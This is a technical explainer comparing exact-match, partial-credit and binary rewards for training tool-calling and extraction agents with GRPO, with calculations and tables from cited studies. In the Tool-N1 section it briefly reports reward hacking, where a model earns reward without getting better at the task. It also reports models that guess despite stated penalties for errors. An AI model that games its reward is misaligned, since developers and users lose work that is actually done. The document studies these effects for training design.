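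Penalizing errors can change which system is better to use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a test of a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the average scores when the prompt did not mention how errors would be scored.

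| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models based on accuracy alone, but would adopt it for all four with a penalty of 1. The test used default settings, so its results aren't a fair ranking of the models.

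### Can a model tell when to leave a field blank?

The threshold helps only if the agent has some idea of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this caveat about its own scoring rule, which gives the agent an incentive but not the knowledge to act on it.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply directly to Kalai and colleagues in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues text according to statistical patterns. In their view, it has no representation of its own knowledge, so no reward can train it when to abstain. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks answers that fail. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

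The reply goes too far, because a model can produce "I don't know" or null like any other text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn patterns of abstention from its training data. The success of an external check is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't show that penalties can't work.

There is also evidence that models have usable information about their own errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the error rate of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fell steadily as its confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of questions. When the model was allowed to abstain but given no threshold, it tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. It is more cautious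 than always guessing, but far too low for an agent that pays invoices.

Models adjust less well to a penalty stated in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a correct answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so the failure was in how they acted on that confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind" to such instructions, and reports more success using the penalties as a training reward.

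The four models in the SimpleQA test abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the safeguard. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold in their prompts.

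Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, raise a more moderate objection than Ackermann and Emanuilov. They conjecture that models can't separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to remove the errors without also removing many correct answers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent gets 80% of fields right and is 80% confident in every one. No penalty would then make it leave out only the mistakes. With a penalty of 3 it should fill in every field, including the 20% that are wrong, and with a penalty of 9 it should leave every field blank and lose the 80% that are right.

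Yona and colleagues propose that models instead express how uncertain they are. In a structured answer, the agent could put a confidence value next to each field, and whoever receives the answer could then decide which values to use and which to check.

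## How does each rule affect learning when it is the reward?

GRPO changes a model only when rollouts of the same task receive different rewards. An agent that is still weak at a task rarely returns a perfect record, so under exact match, every rollout scores zero in most groups, and those groups have no effect. Under partial credit, rewards differ within almost every group, so the model has something to learn from. But partial credit also rewards records that contain mistakes, and under some conditions the model settles on one of those and takes a very long time to reach the perfect record.

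### Groups without a perfect record

Suppose a record has ten fields and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its rollouts are perfect. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no perfect record is

(1 − 0.028)⁸ = 0.80

So under exact match, the agent learns nothing from about 80% of its groups. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

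| Accuracy per field | Perfect rollouts | Groups with no perfect record | Groups with only perfect records | Groups with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 95% | 60% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 0% | 45% | 55% |

At 95% accuracy per field, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, so the problem disappears. At 99%, almost half the groups have no effect because all eight records are perfect. Partial credit wouldn't help there, since it also gives eight perfect records the same reward.

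Using field accuracy as the reward helps a great deal when the model gets each field right 70% of the time. A group then has no effect only if all eight rollouts have the same number of correct fields, which happens about once in 27,000 groups. A record with eight correct fields usually has a positive advantage and one with six usually has a negative advantage, though both contain errors.

*BOW* (2025) makes the same argument for a different task, in which a model reasons about the next word of a text. A second, fixed model reads the reasoning, and the probability it then assigns to the right word is the graded reward. An attempt that misses the word can therefore still get a higher reward for coming closer.

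The 80% figure assumes all tasks are equally hard. If the agent got 95% of fields right on half the documents and 45% on the other half, its average would still be 70%. Under exact match, 98% of groups for the easy documents would affect training, but only 0.3% of groups for the hard ones would, so training would mostly improve the agent where it was already good.

A group that is mostly zeros can still contribute to learning. *SEVA* reports five to seven zeros in every eight rollouts for its fact-checking agent, which would leave one to three successes for comparison. Partial credit also needs rollouts with different scores. If the agent misreads the total in the same way every time and gets the other nine fields right, all eight rollouts score 0.9 and the group has no effect.

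### Keeping the reward binary

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, keeps an all-or-nothing reward. If the rollouts for a task are all right or all wrong, they contribute nothing to the update, so DAPO's dynamic sampling step drops the task and samples others until the batch is full. Without this step, those rollouts would still take up places in the batch, making the average update smaller and noisier.

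The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Dynamic sampling raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of their five changes to plain GRPO. They added the changes one at a time, with dynamic sampling last, so its gain might have been different in another order.

The method has to generate many rollouts that it never uses. At 70% per field, only about one group in five is usable, so the agent needs about 39 rollouts for each usable group of eight. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a variant that stays with the same task until it has at least one success and one failure. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the expected number of rollouts is

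1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is about 35 when 2.8% of rollouts are perfect and about 3 when 60% are. The paper also warns that published training curves usually count model updates, and there may be five times as many sampling rounds. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the few longest responses already determine generation time. That argument is probably weaker for short JSON records of similar length.

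Other tests of dynamic sampling are less favourable. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper suggests that the filter removed correct responses and left only worse ones to compare. But the filter in *DAPO* removes whole groups, so the two implementations may have differed.

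*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies another weakness. On a hard task, a wrong rollout usually belongs to a group of failures, where its advantage is zero. The filter removes these groups, so every wrong rollout that remains has a negative advantage. Correct rollouts almost always share a group with wrong ones, so the filter keeps them. At a success rate of 2.8%, filtering makes the average advantage of a wrong rollout about 5.5 times as large and barely changes that of a correct one. The paper concludes that training mainly steers the model away from the wrong answers it has produced, when it should reinforce the rare correct ones. Within any single group, though, the advantages still add up to zero, so the total push away from the wrong answers equals the total push towards the correct ones.

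A simpler remedy is to sample more rollouts per task. If 2.8% of rollouts are perfect, a group of 16 has a 37% chance of containing a perfect record, and a group of 64 has an 84% chance. This is not enough for a much weaker agent. If the agent gets each field right 50% of the time, about one rollout in a thousand is perfect, and only 6% of groups of 64 would contain one.

More rollouts help for other reasons too. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 78.9% with two rollouts per problem, 81.3% with four and 84.5% with eight. Going from four to eight doubled the training time.

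Trainers can also begin with easier tasks. If the agent gets 70% of fields right, it returns a perfect four-field record 24% of the time, and 89% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. Once it gets 90% of fields right, it can move on to ten-field records, where 97% of groups contain both. This assumes that what it learns on short records carries over to long ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* automates the choice of tasks by sampling them less often when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. That saves computation, but the agent gets little practice on the hardest tasks until it has improved on others.

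### When one extra field counts as much as a perfect record

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a side effect under partial credit. Here are two groups of eight rollouts on ten-field records:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the best rollout | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy: one at 0.9, seven at 0.8 | 0.8125 | 0.033 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
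| Exact match: one at 1, seven at 0 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward in a group by ten, or adding 0.5 to each, doesn't change the advantages. A rollout that gets one more field right than seven others that tie therefore has the same advantage as the only perfect record among seven failures. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains. The better record gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by one field or by ten.

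Dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts exact-match rewards very little. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to recommend items, calculates that in groups of eight the division changes the relative weight of 0/1 rewards by a factor of at most 1.51, because the standard deviation of a mixed group ranges only from 0.33, for a single success or failure, to 0.5, for four of each. When rewards rise in steps of 1/n, the division can amplify a single step up to n times. The paper's own rewards depended on how many people had named an item, so with 40 people, an item named by one could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40.

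In one run with these rewards, Llama-3.2-3B drifted far from its starting point, and training broke down after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the team controlled the length of its output, and dividing by the standard deviation even improved its results. The paper therefore treats the n-fold amplification as a worst case.

The amplification does most harm when the small difference is accidental. Suppose a scorer compares supplier names by similarity, and a harmless difference in wording gives one answer 0.92 for the record and seven others 0.90. The first answer gets an advantage of 2.65. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on training agents, proves that the noise in the update for a task has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In the table above, the variance under field accuracy is a hundred times smaller than under exact match, so this bound is a hundred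 times higher, all else being equal.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The best rollouts in the table then have advantages of 0.0875 and 0.875, so one extra correct field counts a tenth as much as a perfect record among failures. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division makes the advantage of a single success in a group of eight nearly three times smaller. A trainer who switches to Dr. GRPO may therefore need larger learning steps. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also tests dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the differences between groups.

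*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), on tool-using agents, instead discards any group whose reward variance is below a threshold. This adapts dynamic sampling to graded rewards, which are seldom exactly equal. The threshold is hard to choose because even a small variance may reflect real progress. For example, a group in which one record has an extra correct field has a variance of only 0.001.

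For exact match, the division has a useful effect as well. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p itself, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p. The weight on a small improvement is then

1 / √(p(1 − p))

The formula gives a weight of about 6 to a task with a success rate of 2.8% and 2 to one with 50%, so progress on the hard task counts three times as much. The weighting can't help in the 80% of small groups that contain no perfect record. It is also about 6 for a task that the agent already solves 97% of the time. *What Broke & Why* describes this as a bias, because tasks with a success rate near 50% provide the most information.

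Partial credit can also give a rollout's advantage the wrong sign, because the sign for a partly correct record depends on the rest of its group. Under exact match, in a group with both perfect and imperfect records, every perfect record scores above the mean and every other record below it. Kim compared the signs in small groups with those calculated from 128 rollouts and found that they disagreed most often in groups of two and four. When he deliberately reversed some signs in a separate test, accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs rose, and reversing just 5% lowered it by about four percentage points. For groups of two, adding one rollout and measuring rewards from the group's median raised the result from 78.9% to 83.5%.

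### Probability times advantage

The objections so far concern how GRPO handles partial credit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that partial credit can slow training even if the trainer could calculate every update exactly. They treat credit for a partly correct record as an error in the reward when only a perfect record is useful.

Their argument starts from the way a language model turns scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, each possible output y has its own score s(y), and the softmax function gives its probability:

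π(y) = exp(s(y)) / sum of exp(s(z)) over all outputs z

Let r(y) be the reward for y and V the average reward, weighted by probability. Raising s(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and decreases the probability of every other output z at the rate π(y)π(z). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

change in V per unit of s(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Training moves each score in proportion to this quantity. The term r(y) − V is the output's advantage, so the push on an output is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy returns a perfect record 1% of the time, the same partly correct record 20% of the time and useless records otherwise:

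| Record | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.01 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.016 |
| Partly correct | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.284 |
| All others together | 0.79 | −1 | −0.38 | −0.300 |

The average reward is −0.62. The perfect record has the larger advantage, but the partly correct record is 20 times as likely, so training pushes it more than 17 times harder. If the other records scored 0.5, which is more typical of field accuracy, training would still push the partly correct record about 11 times harder.

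The probability of the perfect record can even fall. Suppose the remaining 79% is spread evenly over 79 useless records. The perfect record's score rises, but the partly correct record's score rises so much faster that every other record loses probability, including the perfect one.

If the partly correct record also gets a reward of −1, the push on the perfect record rises only slightly, to 0.020. More importantly, the push on the partly correct record falls to −0.004. The perfect record is then the only one with a positive push, so its probability grows proportionally faster than that of any other record.

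In real training, a record's probability determines how often it is sampled and can be reinforced. A partly correct record with a probability of 20% appears in 83% of groups of eight samples, while a perfect record with a probability of 1% appears in only 8%. GRPO therefore reinforces the partly correct record many times before it samples the perfect one.

### How long training can stall

Theorem 1 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares two training runs that differ only in whether a mediocre output gets a mediocre reward or the lowest reward. If the best output's initial probability is small enough, the run with the mediocre reward takes longer to bring the average true reward within a small distance of the maximum. This delay grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

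The full version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is only one task, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.
- Each output has its own parameters, so changing one output's score doesn't directly change another's.
- There is one best output and one mediocre output. All the others earn the same reward, which is zero or less.
- The mediocre output's reward is positive and above the initial average.
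- The best output starts with a very low probability. The bad outputs together start with a probability of at most a tenth of the mediocre reward, and also above a certain minimum.

If the mediocre reward is 0.8, the theorem requires the bad outputs to have a combined probability of at most 8%, so it describes an agent that already returns the same mediocre record more than 90% of the time. The example with probabilities of 20% and 1% illustrates the push but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

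The delay has two stages. First, the best output becomes rarer as the policy moves towards the mediocre one. Then, once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output, the average reward is close to that output's reward, so its advantage is almost zero. The best output still has a positive advantage but hardly any probability. The updates are therefore tiny, and the policy barely changes.

If q is the best output's initial probability, the slow run takes time of at least order q^(−14/13) and the fast run at most order q^(−1). These exponents are close, so making q a million times smaller increases the ratio between the two limits only about threefold. The true difference may be larger, because the theorem gives a minimum for the slow run and a maximum for the fast one.

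Shang and colleagues also simulated small policies with five outputs, with rewards of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre output started at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policies first moved to the mediocre output and stalled there, longest when the best output started at 5%. When the mediocre output's reward was −1 instead, they moved directly to the best one. Estimating the updates from samples produced the same pattern. The three bad outputs started with a combined probability of 35% to 45%, so the effect can occur well beyond the theorem's narrow conditions.

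This result complicates the case for partial credit. Partial credit makes rewards vary more at the start, which gives training more differences to learn from. In the three-row example above, the variance is 0.54 with partial credit and 0.04 without. But in the theorem, the run with the higher initial variance is slower, because its variance collapses when the policy settles on the mediocre output.

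### Records that share most of their fields

The assumption that each output has its own parameters is unrealistic for structured answers. A language model uses the same weights to produce the perfect invoice and the one with a wrong total, and the two texts differ in only one number. An update that makes one more likely may also make the other more likely.

Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a list of numbers, its feature vector. The inner product of two vectors measures how far a push on one output carries over to the other. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5. In the earlier example, half of the partly correct record's push of 0.284 carries over to the perfect record, bringing the perfect record's total push to 0.158. The total is only 0.018 with the exact-match reward, so partial credit would initially push the perfect record almost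 nine times as hard.

Theorem 4 in the paper covers cases like this, with further conditions on the vectors. When the two outputs are similar, the mediocre reward no longer causes the long delay. When they are similar enough, the mediocre reward is necessary, because a policy that gets the lowest reward for the mediocre output never comes close to the maximum. If the vectors point in opposing directions, the mediocre reward delays training even more, and in some cases the policy never reaches the best output.

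When two JSON records differ in one value, it is unclear whether training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. They share nearly all their text, which suggests that it would. But where one has 1208 and the other has 1280, raising the probability of 1208 leaves less for 1280.

A simple model with separate fields gives another view. Suppose the agent can adjust each field's chance of being right independently, through one score per field. Let p be the chance for a particular field, n the number of fields and V the chance that the whole record is right. The push on the field's score is

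field accuracy: p(1 − p) / n

exact match: V(1 − p)

| Situation | Field accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fields at 70%, push on each | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Ten fields at 95%, push on each | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Nine fields at 95% and one at 5%, push on the weak field | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Nine fields at 95% and one at 5%, push on each strong field | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Field accuracy gives a stronger learning signal than exact match when the agent is weak, and a weaker one when it is strong. For a record with ten equally accurate fields, the two signals are equally strong when each field is right about 77% of the time. Exact match also concentrates on the field that is most often wrong, because its signal for each field is proportional to that field's error rate. Field accuracy gives no stronger signal for a field that is right 5% of the time than for one that is right 95% of the time.

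In this model, partial credit never traps the agent in a flawed record, because learning the currency doesn't make the correct total any rarer. Whether partial credit traps a real model depends on how much the fields interfere with each other during training. The figures also describe average updates without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In practice, an exact-match reward at 70% accuracy per field gives no signal in most groups and a strong one in a few.

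### Two constraints at a time

Shang and colleagues tested their argument on language models with constraints from IFBench, a benchmark for following instructions. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints to each. One pair they used required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 rollouts per prompt. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the binary reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

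One constraint in this pair was much easier for the model at the start. The model learned only that constraint under the partial reward, but learned both under the binary reward. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. The model initially met these two constraints about equally often, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same contrast on their own pairs of constraints.

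In the setting of the main Qwen experiment, the binary reward taught the model both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently because of small variations in how the graphics processors calculate. A developer who needs both constraints might accept those odds, since two runs would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. A developer who could settle for a model that reliably meets only the easier constraint would probably choose the partial reward.

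The large groups also made the binary reward more likely to work. If one response in a thousand met both constraints at the start, about 9% of groups of 96 would contain a success, compared with 0.8% of groups of eight. A developer who can run only eight rollouts per task should therefore expect more failed runs than Shang and colleagues had.

GRPO's division helps explain what happened under the partial reward. Once every response meets the easier constraint, the rewards in a group are 0.5 and 1. After the division, these give the same advantages as 0 and 1, so from then on the partial reward works like the binary one. The model can still learn the harder constraint if it sometimes meets it by chance, but not if learning the easier one has made such responses too rare. *DAPO* describes a similar loss of variety in plain GRPO, where the responses in some groups became nearly identical as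 training went on.

The corresponding case for a ten-field record is an agent that always gets nine fields right and rarely gets the tenth. Its rewards are 0.9 and 1. After the division, these again give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Learning then depends on whether the agent still tries different values for the tenth field.

An uneven start doesn't always cause a stall. In an appendix, Shang and colleagues report two more pairs of constraints in which Qwen3-1.7B initially met one far more often than the other. Under the partial reward, it quickly learned both constraints in each pair, while under the binary reward it learned both in one pair and neither in the other. They note that the binary reward often fails when the model almost never meets both constraints at first, which is the problem of groups without a perfect record. They also cite a study in which starting with partial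 rewards and later switching to binary ones worked better in such cases than using binary rewards throughout.

The experiments show that each rule can succeed where the other fails, but not how often. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour, so the success rate among the published pairs is weak evidence of the general rate. They also measured success on the training prompts.

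The theory covers rewards for complete outputs on a single task. It doesn't cover agents that take many steps, or how training on one document affects performance on another. The models in the experiments had between one and three billion parameters and wrote ordinary text that had to meet two requirements. An invoice has eight or more fields that the agent has to find in a document. Experiments on tool calls are closer to the invoice task because the arguments of a tool call are fields with definite correct values.

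## Which reward has trained better agents in direct comparisons?

Two studies of tool calling reached opposite conclusions about whether to give credit for partly correct calls. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, April 2025) reported that models learned better when each correct part of a call earned credit. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2025) reported better results when only a completely correct call earned credit. Both studies trained models with GRPO and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). But their partial-credit rewards gave credit for different things, and neither study tested the reward that worked better in the other.

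### What each reward pays for one call

Qian and colleagues first pair the predicted calls with the gold calls so that the total score is as high as possible. They then add up three kinds of match:

- Tool names: the number of names that appear in both sets of calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Parameter names: the same fraction for each gold call's parameter names, added up over the calls.
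- Values: one point for each gold parameter with the correct value.

The sum is rescaled to run from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × match / maximum − 3

maximum = 1 + number of gold calls + number of gold parameters

The model earns one more point if its reasoning, calls and reply appear in the required format, so the total reward ranges from −3 to 4.

The earlier order for 150 shares has four arguments: order type, symbol, price and amount. A perfect match scores 6, with 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 4 for the values. If the agent writes 1500 instead of 150, it gets only 3 for the values, and its match score falls to 5. Its correctness reward is then 6 × 5/6 − 3 = 2, and the format point brings the total to 3.

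Zhang and colleagues used a binary reward, which is 1 if the format is right and the call matches the gold call in its name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with two partial-credit schemes. One gives 0.2 for the right format even if the call is wrong, and the other adds 0.2 for the right function name. The table shows what five versions of the share order, all in the right format, earn under these rules, assuming that a perfect call still earns 1 under the partial scheme.

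| Agent's call | ToolRL reward | Tool-N1, format and name credit | Tool-N1, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1500 shares instead of 150 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Amount left out | 2.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All four values wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong tool, all arguments right | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Tool-N1's partial-credit scheme gives an agent 0.4 whether it gets three arguments right or none, so the scheme can't reward progress on the arguments, which is the main reason to use partial credit for structured answers.

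The last row shows a weakness in ToolRL's formula: as printed, it gives credit for arguments even when the tool is wrong. *MATCH* (2026) calls this credit leakage and gives points for arguments only if they belong to the right tool. It also rejects a purely binary reward as too sparse.

### Four levels of strictness in ToolRL

Qian and colleagues trained three small models with their original reward and with three stricter versions. The first requires the set of tool names and each call's set of parameter names to match exactly, but still scores each value separately. The second requires all of a call's arguments to match. The strictest gives credit only if the whole set of calls matches. All four give a separate point for format.

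The table gives the results on BFCL in percent. Non-Live tasks come from researchers or are synthetic, while Live tasks come from users. BFCL checks some Non-Live calls by comparing them with a reference and others by running them. The last two columns show how often the model called a tool when one was relevant and how often it made no call when none was.

| Model and reward | Overall | Non-Live, compared | Non-Live, run | Live | Multi-turn | Relevant tool | No relevant tool |
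|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 46.2 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 2.3 | 100 | 56.4 |
| Exact names | 40.7 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 48.9 | 2.0 | 100 | 24.8 |
| Exact arguments | 37.7 | 77.9 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 1.6 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Exact set of calls | 36.7 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 41.3 | 2.1 | 100 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 53.0 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Exact names | 52.1 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 83.3 | 78.1 |
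| Exact arguments | 51.4 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 68.6 | 4.3 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| Exact set of calls | 51.4 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 44.1 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 56.9 | 1.4 | 94.4 | 62.2 |
| Exact names | 39.8 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 52.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 56.7 |
| Exact arguments | 38.6 | 59.8 | 71.9 | 50.6 | 0.3 | 94.4 | 55.7 |
| Exact set of calls | 36.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 49.0 | 1.1 | 83.3 | 61.9 |

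The original reward has the best overall score for every model. It beats the strictest version by 9.5 points for the smaller Qwen model, 1.6 for the larger one and about 8 for Llama.

Under the strictest reward, the smaller Qwen model correctly declined only 12.2% of the requests that no tool could answer, down from 56.4% under the original reward. Its accuracy on the compared Non-Live calls fell only from 78.0% to 76.4%, so most of the loss has little to do with filling in arguments. The Live score also fell, probably because it includes requests that no tool could answer.

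This model also became much less likely to decline unanswerable requests when Qian and colleagues changed other parts of the reward. In one test, they kept the original partial credit but shrank the range of the correctness reward from six points to two, leaving the format reward at one point. The model's overall score fell to 39.5%, and it declined only 16.4% of unanswerable requests. Its behaviour may therefore depend as much on the balance between the format and correctness rewards as on partial credit.

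The stricter versions may have changed that balance too. The paper says the rest of the calculation stayed the same. If that includes the maximum of 6 in the share example, a perfect call under the strictest version earns 6 × 1/6 − 3 = −2 and any other call earns −3. Getting the whole call right would then be worth one point, no more than getting the format right. If the team reset the maximum to 1, a perfect call would earn six points more than any other. The paper doesn't say which maximum the team used.

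The Llama results are better evidence for partial credit. Shrinking the range of the correctness reward lowered Llama's overall score by only 1.6 points, far less than the strictest version did. Its score on compared Non-Live calls also fell with each stricter version, from 74.4% to 52.0%. The evidence from the larger Qwen model is weak, because its scores with the three stricter versions are within a point of each other, and shrinking the range lowered its score about as much as making the reward stricter did.

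### The binary reward in Tool-N1

Zhang and colleagues tested their rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model than any in ToolRL's test of strictness. They also tried a binary reward that ignored whether the model had written out its reasoning in the required format.

| Reward | Non-Live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, format required | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
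| Partial credit for format and function name | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |
| Binary, format not required | 87.63% | 76.24% | 81.94% |

Agents trained with the binary reward and a required format scored highest on both the Live and Non-Live tasks. They beat agents trained with partial credit for format alone by only 0.7 points on Live tasks and 1.4 on Non-Live tasks. Also giving credit for the function name lowered the Live score by another three points but raised the Non-Live score by 0.7.

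Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without getting better at the task. The drop on Live tasks is also consistent with the stall that Shang and colleagues describe, in which steady credit for the easy part of a task slows learning of the rest.

The format requirement mattered at least as much as the type of reward. Removing it from the binary reward lowered the score on Live tasks by 4.1 points, slightly more than the 3.8-point gap between the best binary reward and the worst partial one. A comparison that changed both the format requirement and the reward type could have favoured either type.

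### Why both results can be right

ToolRL's strictest reward gives a separate point for format and otherwise requires the whole call to be right. Tool-N1's format-only partial scheme works the same way, so ToolRL's reward is closer to that scheme than to Tool-N1's binary reward. ToolRL therefore never tested a reward that is zero whenever anything is wrong. Tool-N1 did, but it never tested credit for single arguments.

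The training settings differ as well:

| Setting | ToolRL | Tool-N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the reward test | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training examples | 4,000 | 69,653 |
| Passes through the data | 15 | 7 |
| Rollouts per example | 4 | 5 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | none | small |

A full run with these settings produces about 240,000 rollouts in ToolRL and 2.4 million in Tool-N1. Tool-N1's model therefore had about ten times as many chances to produce a fully correct call, which matters most when the reward is binary.

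The two teams also measured different abilities. Tool-N1's results cover four kinds of Live and Non-Live task, all of which require at least one tool call. ToolRL's overall score also covers multi-turn tasks and requests that no tool can answer, where its smaller Qwen model lost the most.

Starting ability may explain much of the disagreement. Before training in ToolRL, Qwen 1.5B got 16.0% of the compared Non-Live calls right, Llama 17.4% and Qwen 3B 42.5%. If every training task had been about as hard as those calls, a group of four rollouts would have contained no correct call 50%, 46% and 11% of the time, respectively. The models that started weakest also lost the most under the strictest reward.

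Tool-N1's model started much higher. Zhang and colleagues give two figures for the untrained model on Non-Live tasks, 73.9% and 86.5%. Even at 73.9%, only about 0.1% of groups of five would contain no correct call, so a binary reward would rarely score every call in a group zero. They also report that training with the binary reward improved their models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters only a little, but improved larger ones much more.

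This explanation is incomplete because the low starting scores partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Imitating 400 worked examples was enough to raise Qwen 1.5B's score on compared Non-Live calls from 16% to 65%. All four versions of ToolRL's reward give separate credit for format, so a model could learn the format early in training even under the strictest version, and fully correct calls would then be much more common. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern.

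Neither paper mentions repeating its reward comparison with different random seeds, so the variation between runs that differ only in seed is unknown. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. Tool-N1's lead of 0.7 points over format credit on Live tasks is therefore weak evidence, but Llama's loss of 22 points on compared Non-Live calls is much harder to explain by chance.

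Small changes in the training method can also matter as much as the reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026) used ToolRL's 4,000 examples and partial credit, but changed how GRPO normalises several rewards together. The share of calls with every field right rose from 63.4% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by about 1.4 points for two newer Qwen models. These gains are as large as the differences between rewards in Tool-N1.

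### A search agent trained with three seeds

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for question answering, with repeated runs. It trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to search Wikipedia and give a short answer. The first reward required the answer to match the reference exactly after normalisation. The second gave credit for shared words, using the token F1 described earlier. The third also used token F1, but gave at least 0.1 to any answer in the right format.

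The team trained each version with three random seeds and kept the model, data, prompt and search tool the same. For each seed, all three versions saw the data in the same order. The test covered 51,713 questions in seven sets, six of which came from datasets the model had not trained on.

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, even when the test was scored by exact match. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance of it coming last all three times would be 1 in 27, or about 4%. The best run answered 35.2% of questions exactly right, up from 9.2% before training.

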